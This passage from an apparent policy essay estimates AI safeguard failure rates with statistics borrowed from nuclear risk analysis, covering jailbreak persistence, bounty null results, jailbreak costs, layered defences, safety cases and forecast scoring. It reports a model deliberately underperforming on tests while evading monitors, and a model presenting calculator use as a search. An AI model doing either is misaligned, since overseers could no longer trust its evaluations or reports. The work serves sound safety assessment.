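Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), staff at the US nuclear regulator, object to this comparison. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, they argue that a worldwide average treats reactors of different designs, sites and decades as interchangeable. Recent estimates for individual US plants average about one accident per 20,000 reactor-years. If that had been the true rate all along, the chance of at least one accident in the US record would have been about 17 per cent. The single US accident, at Three Mile Island, therefore doesn't refute the plants' estimates. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between the models and world experience is a good reason to re-examine the models.

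Raju's comparison has a related weakness, because accidents at old reactors don't directly measure the safety of new designs. He replies that even if safety has improved exponentially, the makers' figures are almost impossible to reconcile with the record. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 allows a fairer test because it covered reactors of the period. It predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the actual worldwide rate has been about four times as high, and was ten times as high over the first 4,000 reactor-years. In January 1979, the regulator had stated that it did not regard the study's overall risk figures as reliable.

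Bizet and Lévêque (2016) point out that for 400 reactors, a rate based on past accidents implies a major accident every 25 years, while a typical model-based rate implies one every 2,500. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* rejects the usual assumption that accidents are independent, and finds that Fukushima alone raised the estimated risk for the following year tenfold.

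### What an adaptive opponent changes

In both industries, the people responsible for a system greatly underestimated the risk of failure, and detailed analysis reduced the error without removing it. Analysts left out some routes to failure and underestimated others. AI developers have the same problem, since they can't test for jailbreaks that nobody has thought of. But the size of the error doesn't carry over, so it would be arbitrary to multiply a developer's estimate by four or ten because the Reactor Safety Study was wrong by that much.

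A safeguard's past record is a poorer guide to future failures when it faces attackers rather than chance hazards such as cold weather, because an attacker can study it, look for its weakest point and keep exploiting it. After months without a jailbreak, someone can find a reliable one, and the failure rate may jump from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent for anyone who knows the method. Reliability engineers often assume that accidents occur at a constant rate, which would be a bad assumption here.

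The dispute about how to count Fukushima is even harder to settle for AI safeguards. If a thousand people copy one published jailbreak, an engineer studying causes would count one failure, while someone estimating harm would have to count every successful use. Nuclear analysts at least know how many reactors ran and for how long, but AI companies have no such count of attempted misuse. Misuse can also go unnoticed, unlike the loss of a Shuttle.

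Some differences favour AI developers. An attacker may give up or fear getting caught. A company can ban accounts or block a known jailbreak within days, whereas NASA grounded the Shuttle fleet for more than two years while it redesigned the boosters. Companies can also pay skilled people to attack their safeguards thousands of times before anyone suffers harm, but NASA could not run enough test flights to measure how often the Shuttle failed.

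## How to turn test results into a probability of failure

A safeguard test produces a count, such as 44 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts. Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely the safeguard is to fail once the public can use the model. Converting the count into that probability takes mostly simple arithmetic, but the result depends on assumptions about attackers, and different assumptions can change it by a factor of ten or more.

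### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In Anthropic's automated test of its Constitutional Classifiers, 4.4 per cent of attacks got through. With p at that rate, the formula gives a 51 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and 99 per cent in 100.

The published 4.4 per cent is an average over thousands of machine-written prompts, not a p of this kind. Some of the prompts may work nearly every time, and most may never work. If each prompt either always worked or never did, someone who picked one at random and kept resending it would have a 4.4 per cent chance of success after one attempt and still 4.4 per cent after 100. The formula would be right for a person who drew a fresh prompt from Anthropic's set each time, but real attackers don't have that set.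 For attackers who don't learn from their failures, the formula gives a maximum, and the true figure can be much lower.

Prompt injection measurements show how large the gap can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report attack success rates by number of attempts for two older Claude models. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives similar figures and also covers competitors' models.

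| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 5 card also describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Of these attempts, 0.56 per cent succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about 27 of the 40 would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. A few weak scenarios accounted for most of the successes.

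Readers can therefore see from Anthropic's recent cards how much persistence helps an attacker, at least for prompt injection. They can't work this out from OpenAI's score of 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra's refusals under jailbreaks, because it is a single rate.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful request its own chance of success per attempt. It describes the spread of those chances with a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large n, the share of requests still unanswered after n attempts is then about C × n^(−α), where C depends on both parameters. This share shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. For Opus 4.5, the share of attacks that had not yet succeeded fell from 66.4 per cent after 10 attempts to 37 per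 cent after 100, a factor of 0.56. If it fell by the same factor again, about 21 per cent would remain after 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of 79 per cent.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests, using three kinds of attack on two fairly small models. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. When they applied the simple formula to each request separately, the average error was 12.04 points, and the predictions were almost always too low because the formula treats a request that has failed 100 times as one that can never succeed. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test can be wrong about which attack is more dangerous. The fitted α and β apply only to the requests and the attack that produced them.

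### Null results

A test with no successes still puts an upper limit on how often successes occur. If the true probability of success is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Any higher p would have produced at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. The rule also works when n counts hours of testing instead of attempts, if discoveries arrive at a constant average rate.

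| Test that found no universal jailbreak | Hours | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty on Anthropic's prototype classifiers | 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Bounty on Anthropic's final 2026 system | 1,736 | 1 per 580 hours |
| Public bounty on Opus 4.8 before the launch of Claude Fable 5 | 1,000 | 1 per 330 hours |
| Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 | 74 | 1 per 25 hours |

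The 3,000-hour result was therefore consistent with a rate as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the public demo would have produced three or four on average, and Anthropic confirmed one. The two results would be consistent even if the systems had been identical, because a single discovery in the combined 6,700 hours would have a 55 per cent chance of falling in the demo. The demo disproved only the stronger conclusion that no universal jailbreak existed, which the bounty had not supported.

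The true rate could be anywhere between zero and the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A short test gives a high limit even when the safeguard is excellent. For example, the 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's launch are compatible with one jailbreak for every two weeks of full-time work by four people.

The larger problem is assuming a constant rate, because some testers find jailbreaks faster than others. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. If only 5 per cent of the 3,000 bounty hours came from people with comparable skill, those people tested for 150 hours, and the upper limit for them is one jailbreak per 50 hours. Applying the rule of three to the bounty's 183 active participants instead of to hours gives an upper limit of one successful participant in 61.

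An attacker's later hours also tend to be more productive than the earlier ones, because attackers build on what they have learned. Nobody passed every level of the seven-day demo in its first five days, which made those days a poor guide to the last two, when four participants did. If successes had been equally likely on every day, the chance of all four falling on the last two days would have been 0.7 per cent. Cash prizes may be part of the explanation, because Anthropic offered them only from the third day.

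### Jailbreaks nobody has found yet

When a test finds jailbreaks, how often each kind recurs helps show how likely undiscovered kinds are to turn up. Good–Turing estimation divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations, which gives the approximate chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose red-teamers submit 200 successful attacks that use 30 different techniques, and 12 of those techniques appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. If another 200 successful attacks mostly repeat known techniques, and only two techniques appear just once among all 400 attacks, the estimate falls to 2/400, or 0.5 per cent. The developer has then probably seen most of what this group of attackers can do.

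Software engineers face the same question in fuzzing, where a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software to expose errors. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats each distinct behaviour of the software, such as a path through its code, as a species for the fuzzer to discover. The chance that the next input reveals a new species is an upper bound on the chance that it reveals a new vulnerability. In one example, the chance of discovering a new path was 2 in 100 million, so the fuzzer needed about 50 million more inputs to find one.

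Böhme's *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the method to campaigns that have found no errors and shows how to project the risk that would remain after further testing. This approach is more informative than the rule of three, which uses only the number of tests. If a fuzzer keeps finding new behaviour, testing is incomplete even if nothing has crashed.

Developers could do something similar by recording which technique each attack used and how far it got. The estimate would depend on how they sorted the attacks, because counting small variations as separate techniques leaves many more that appear only once than grouping them broadly does. A fuzzer produces inputs by a fixed random procedure, so its later inputs resemble its earlier ones, but red-teamers share ideas, follow rewards and get bored, and the people who attack the released product may work quite differently.

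### From a small test to deployment

A popular model answers billions of queries a day, while a safety test may contain a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this difference by measuring how close each test query came to causing a failure. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds to it with a particular harmful output. A query that doesn't produce that output when sent once may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Researchers can often calculate this probability from those the model assigns to each successive word.

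Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows in a regular way with the number of queries. They convert each query's elicitation probability, p, to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. On a graph of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, the points fall roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set.

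In the invented example below, a developer has measured the first two rows. The logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, and the developer assumes this continues.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
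| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 single queries would almost certainly have found nothing in this example. Among a million queries, the developer should expect at least one query that works about once in every 15 tries.

For the real experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This error matters most for developers because it makes a model look safer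 than it is.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a large deployment would contain the harmful text. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 500,000, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. They are too imprecise to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 5,000, but a developer could still use them to learn that a failure that never appeared in testing is likely after release.

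Most of these experiments looked for one specific sentence, though a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term. Its forecasts of whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts were right 75 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test, and they assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source. Past conversations may satisfy that assumption for everyday failures, such as those OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the assumption is much less plausible for people who change their approach after each refusal.

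### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI expressed its results in dollars, which makes them easier to compare with what an attacker might be willing to spend. The $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are averages, equal to the cost of a random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and the first is harder to find when ten jailbreaks are slight variations on one idea than when they are unrelated.

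Timm and colleagues therefore also calculated what a careful attacker would pay to find the first candidate that works. Their attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests, as FAR.AI's own test did, then tries those that pass on 103, enough to be reasonably sure that a candidate works on at least 75 per cent of requests. The expected cost is the product of the price of one attempt, the average number of attempts per candidate, the number of candidates needed and a correction for near-duplicates.

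Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs 2 cents and 10 per cent of candidates survive the first step. The attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which cost 35 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs $17.50. Correcting for duplicates by a factor of 2 raises this to $35.

For the harm areas where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks, the calculated cost was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures depend on how sensibly the attacker searches. If the attacker skips the quick first step, the median across the five areas rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

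FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used the rule of three to estimate the minimum cost of finding one. It is 95 per cent confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200, if a universal jailbreak exists. The same figure applies to biological requests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where FAR.AI also found none. The figure reflects how much testing FAR.AI did, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest.

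The limit also applies only to someone searching the same collection of techniques with FAR.AI's tools. Those techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and FAR.AI tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random. None was a universal jailbreak, but up to 0.3 per cent of all the combinations, or some 300,000, could still be. The limit doesn't cover an expert who invents a new technique. At an assumed $300 per hour, $14,200 would pay for 47 hours of expert work, and the UK AI Security Institute, with its privileged access, often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards. However, the formula leaves out the cost of building the tools and replacing banned accounts, which would make an attack more expensive.

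### Layers that fail together

Suppose refusal training fails against 10 per cent of attacks, a classifier against 5 per cent and monitoring against 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that 2 per cent of attacks are disguised in a way that each layer misses 90 per cent of the time, and that the layers do slightly better against all other attacks, so their overall failure rates stay at 10, 5 and 20 per cent. About 73 per cent of disguised attacks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) get past all three layers, which adds 1.46 percentage points to the combined failure rate. All other attacks add 0.05 points. The combined rate is therefore about 1.5 per cent, fifteen times the first answer, even though testing each layer separately would give the same results as before. If the layers' failures overlapped completely,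 the combined rate would be 5 per cent, the failure rate of the strongest layer.

Developers can avoid guessing whether layers fail independently by testing each layer on the attacks that beat the previous ones. Sharma and colleagues in effect did this with a sample of queries from the 2025 bounty. Adding a classifier on requests cut the attack success rate from about 14 to 2 per cent, and adding another on answers cut it to 0.5 per cent. The second classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the attacks that had got past everything else. That quarter is the right number to multiply by when estimating the chance that an attack beats every layer, even if the classifier's miss rate on attacks in general is different.

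The Opus 5 card allows the same calculation. Probes that inspect incoming material reduced successful injection attempts from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent, so they missed about a third of the attempts that would have fooled the model. Anthropic writes that its next layer, a classifier on the model's actions, forces an attack to defeat both "independently". The classifier acts at a different point, but that alone doesn't make its failures independent of the probes' failures. A low miss rate on attacks that had already got past the probes would be better evidence. For its 2026 jailbreak classifiers, Anthropic reports that the probe and the external classifier catch different things, which suggests that their failures overlap less than they might.

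### From a jailbreak to harm

A developer has to estimate several more quantities and multiply them to get from a jailbreak rate to residual risk. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Assumed value | Running total per year |
|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try to cause a particular kind of harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting a working jailbreak | 5% | 50 |
| Chance of escaping monitoring for long enough | 40% | 20 |
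| Chance that the answers give a real capability gain | 10% | 2 |
| Chance of completing the remaining steps and causing harm | 1% | 0.02 |

The result is 0.02 harmful events per year, or one every 50 years. If each event caused $500 million of damage, the expected loss would be $10 million a year. Halving either the jailbreak rate or the share of people who escape monitoring would halve the expected loss.

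Each of the five inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 243. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the combined error would typically be a factor of about 12, giving a range from one event in 600 years to one in about four years.

Using averages can also underestimate the risk when a few people are much more skilled than the rest. Suppose ten of the 1,000 have an 80 per cent chance of getting a jailbreak, an 80 per cent chance of escaping monitoring and a 50 per cent chance of completing the attack. The others are slightly less capable than before, so the averages across all 1,000 don't change. The expected number of events still rises to about 0.33 per year, or one every three years, and the ten skilled people account for nearly all of it. Multiplying the percentages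 gives the right answer only if each one describes the people who got through the previous step.

Developers can estimate some of these inputs from tests, using red-teaming for the jailbreak rate, recall tests for monitoring, and comparisons with weaker models for capability gain. They have far less evidence on how many people try to cause harm and how many could complete the attempt, and the probability of failure depends just as much on those two numbers.

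### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A calculated risk is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated risk is very small. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

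Suppose a developer calculates that a safeguard's yearly risk of failure is 1 in 10,000. An outsider thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the developer's argument is flawed and that, if so, the risk is 1 in 100. The outsider's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 900. Further testing that reduced the calculated risk to 1 in a million would barely change this estimate, because the possibility of a flawed argument contributes 1 in 1,000 by itself.

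The chance that a company's argument contains a serious flaw is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and they regard this as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors. Safeguards have a much worse record, and all thirteen image-classifier defences re-tested in 2020 failed. A company's tests may well be more thorough than an academic paper's, but an estimate of one in a thousand would be very generous to the company.

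Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three groups. The calculation may contain a mistake, the model may leave out something important, or the underlying theory may be wrong. For safeguards, a wrong failure rate for a layer would be a mistake in the calculation, and treating the layers as independent would be a flaw in the model. The belief that past attacks are a good guide to future ones might be an error in the theory. The division helps a reviewer decide where to look, since checking the arithmetic won't reveal flaws in the model or the theory.

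When a report puts the risk at one in a billion, extra uncertainty should raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, for moderate probabilities, the uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. They also argue that a second, independent argument helps, in reply to the objection that the problem has no solution because no argument is certain. If the developer in the example had two such arguments, each with a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, both would fail only 1 per cent of the time and the total risk would drop to about 1 in 5,000.

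The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible, such as OpenAI's claim about severe harm from ChatGPT agent. Even if the argument implies zero risk, the formula's second term remains.

### When the attacker adapts

Most of these methods assume that later attacks come from the same process that produced the test results. Attackers who learn violate that assumption, which usually makes the risk higher than estimated. Their chance of success rises with each attempt, so the formula for repeated attempts no longer gives a maximum. When testers find no failures, the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to the methods they used, and the success rate of a new method is unknown. Good–Turing estimation has a similar weakness, because attackers who see common techniques fail have reason to look for rare ones. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to later research.

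The effect is especially large for layered safeguards. Once attackers discover that the disguised attacks in the example work, they will stop using the others, and the combined failure rate will climb from 1.5 per cent towards 73 per cent even if the safeguards stay the same. Sharing makes this faster and cheaper. If one person spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and a thousand people use it, the cost is $14.20 each. People blocked by one company can also move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, so a developer with a low jailbreak rate may displace some harm without preventing it. The correction for flawed arguments also needs adjusting, because attackers search for the flaws, which raises P(X | not A).

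For jailbreaks that spread, the share of time during which a working one exists may be more useful than a failure rate per attempt. Suppose outsiders together spend 100 hours a week searching and find a universal jailbreak every 1,000 hours, the highest rate compatible with the 2025 bounty. They would need about ten weeks on average to find each one. If the developer blocks each jailbreak three days after its discovery, a working one exists 4 per cent of the time, and if blocking takes thirty days, 30 per cent of the time. This delay includes any time between the jailbreak's discovery and the developer learning that it exists.

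## Methods that would make developers' estimates accountable

A developer can calculate an estimate correctly but publicly describe its safeguards only as "robust". To hold the developer to an estimate, outsiders need a written argument they can inspect, a dated forecast they can score, or a test the developer does not control. Developers and governments began trying all three in 2025 and 2026, though seldom for claims about jailbreaks.

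### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "safety case" for a step-by-step explanation of why a developer believes a system is safe enough for a particular kind of release, with evidence for each step. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), distinguishes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not help an attacker much anyway. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could help but argues that the safeguards prevent this.

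Clymer and colleagues worked out a control case for a hypothetical developer. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model) and plots each red-teamer's answered requests against the hours spent. When the developer would have banned a red-teamer's account, it tells them and adds a time penalty instead, because constant bans would make the results erratic. A separate team sets the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

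The developer then converts the delay into risk. Expected yearly harm is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of serious attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people persist before they give up, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change only p(t). Someone who would have had a 5 per cent chance after 12 weeks with an unguarded model now needs 12 weeks plus the time spent evading the safeguards.

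In this invented example, ten people a year make an attempt. Evading the safeguards adds 8 weeks to the first 4 weeks of work and a total of 18 weeks to the first 12.

| Time before giving up | People per year | Chance of success, no AI | Unguarded AI | Guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 3 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 30 weeks | 1 | 3% | 15% | 5% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

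The guarded model adds 0.035 successes a year (0.08 minus 0.045), or about one every 29 years. A universal jailbreak that removed the whole delay would raise this to 0.315 a year, nine times as many.

The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release. It pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might spend. It also commits to correcting the deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts.

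The argument improves accountability mainly because it consists of separate claims, each of which can be shown to be false on its own. If a universal jailbreak stayed usable for two months while the estimated risk rose past the threshold, the claim that the developer would correct problems promptly would be false, even if nobody had been harmed. No finding this specific could have contradicted OpenAI's statement that users "cannot cause severe harm" with ChatGPT agent.

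Clymer and colleagues support many of their claims only with "expert assessment", including the claims that the requests are representative, that the values in the formula are cautious enough and that the worst-case simulation is realistic. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and accept that the method suits harms that take weeks of help from the model, but works badly where a few answers would be enough. The method covers only novices, so the developer has to argue separately that skilled attackers add no significant risk.

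The 2025 argument assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in testing, partly because language models at the time did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when testers told it to evade the monitors. A developer making the same argument today would need new evidence for that assumption.

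The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* offers a less demanding starting point that doesn't require a numerical risk model. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and justifies its conclusion. A developer could follow all five steps and still reach a conclusion too vague to score, but readers would at least know which attacker and harm it had in mind.

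OpenAI has begun to adopt safety cases for model training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The main worry in training is what the model itself might do, so these guidelines don't replace a safety case for misuse after release.

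In November, OpenAI extended the idea of a formal review to the later stages. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders can check the arguments only if OpenAI publishes them.

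Developers could also adopt the format of safety cases from other industries without comparable evidence. A safety case for a reactor can draw on decades of data about pumps and valves, while one for a classifier draws on a few months of red-teaming, and attackers may have changed their methods since. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus in the field and warns that emerging AI safety practices may even undermine established risk management.

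### Scoring a forecast

If a safety case contains probabilities, somebody has to check them against what happens. The usual tool for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The forecaster states a probability beforehand, and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the two. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

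Suppose a developer records four forecasts on the day it releases a model.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will an outside tester find a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse within 90 days? | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Will one find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse within 90 days? | 0.20 | No | 0.04 |
| Will anyone post a working universal jailbreak publicly within 90 days? | 0.10 | Yes | 0.81 |
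| Will a jailbreak that the developer has blocked work again within 90 days? | 0.40 | No | 0.16 |

The score is 1.10 divided by 4, or 0.275, slightly worse than the score for answering 0.50 every time. Nearly three quarters of the error comes from the third question, where the developer was confident and wrong. If it had answered 0.30 instead of 0.10 on that question, it would have scored 0.195.

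Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. If a developer privately believes there is a 30 per cent chance of a jailbreak, its expected score is 0.21 if it reports 30 per cent and 0.25, a worse score, if it reports 10 per cent. A developer with weak safeguards can score well by admitting that they are weak, so the score measures honesty and judgement. Readers need the forecasts themselves to learn how strong the safeguards are.

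An auditor can often detect optimism from as few as 20 forecasts if the events are fairly common. If a developer says 10 per cent on 20 separate questions when the true chance is 30 per cent, an auditor who objects whenever five or more of the events happen would catch it 76 per cent of the time. The same rule would wrongly accuse a developer whose 10 per cent estimates were correct 4 per cent of the time. A company that releases several models a year could answer 20 such questions within about two years. Questions about the same model are related, though, so the real test would be weaker than this calculation.

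The questions should include a time limit, such as whether experts at the UK AI Security Institute will find a universal jailbreak within 40 hours. The institute has found one in every system whose safeguards it attacked, so asking only whether its experts will eventually succeed would provide almost no information. Because developers can influence the answer by limiting testers' access, an outside body should choose the questions and decide the outcomes. A question should count only if testers complete a minimum number of hours on the released version.

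### Forecasts that OpenAI has scored

OpenAI has published and scored forecasts of this general kind, though for ordinary use and not for jailbreaks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by its researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour and then compared the forecasts with measurements from real traffic. To produce the forecasts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in past conversations, a method OpenAI later applied to GPT-5.6 Sol.

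OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and earlier models. They were most useful when behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, they beat the assumption of no change from its predecessor in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate had moved by a factor of 1.5 or more. Across all 20 categories, however, they were on average no better than that assumption.

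The worst error was an underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimated that with a perfectly realistic simulation, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

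They scored the forecasts by likelihood, meaning how probable each forecast had made the counts that followed. For rare behaviour, this works better than the Brier score. The squared difference between 1.7 and 35.2 per 100,000 is about one ten-millionth, so a 21-fold error would have had a negligible effect on a Brier score.

The forecasts were a somewhat weaker test than the word "preregistered" suggests. The team fixed them before looking at the real rates, but after changing its method when GPT-5.4 was already on sale, so nobody could have used those exact numbers to decide on the release. The method also can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Serious misuse is probably rarer than that, and the people responsible for it adapt. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

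OpenAI reported that one of its forecasts was off by a factor of 21 and explained why, so readers can discount its later forecasts accordingly. There is no such track record for its statements about jailbreaks.

### Asking experts about biological risk

Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe quickly, so developers and governments ask experts. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

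| Situation | Median expert estimate per year |
|---|---|
| Conditions at the time of the survey | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| The same AI, with model safeguards and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these figures, the two measures together remove about nine tenths of the risk that the AI adds. A developer could not fairly credit its own safeguards with all of this reduction, because the last row also includes the screening of DNA orders. The experts also judged safeguards as described to them, not the measured performance of any product.

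A decade without such an epidemic would hardly show whether the yearly risk was 0.3 per cent or 1.5 per cent, because the chance of such a decade would be 97 per cent at the lower risk and 86 per cent at the higher. The experts' forecasts of AI progress were easier to check. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by the time the study appeared.

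Experts and superforecasters also disagreed substantially about future biological catastrophes in an earlier tournament with 170 participants, about half from each group. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which reports this disagreement, still treats the forecasts as probably the best available.

Better procedures can help with overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol in which experts investigate a question, discuss it, and each give a best guess with a confidence interval, before their answers are combined. But participants at a 2026 workshop, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), left open whether even superforecasters can usefully estimate how much an AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some also had doubts about replacing human experts with language models, a newer idea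 with little supporting evidence.

Expert estimates are most useful for quantities that red-teaming can't measure, such as how many people will attempt an attack. A developer that relies on these estimates should publish the number of experts and the spread of their answers as well as the median.

### Outside tests and bounties

Testing the deployed version would fill the gap left by GPT-5.5's pre-release tests, provided the result is published regardless of the outcome. At present, both testers and developers select which results to publish. OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the UK institute would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publish only selected results.

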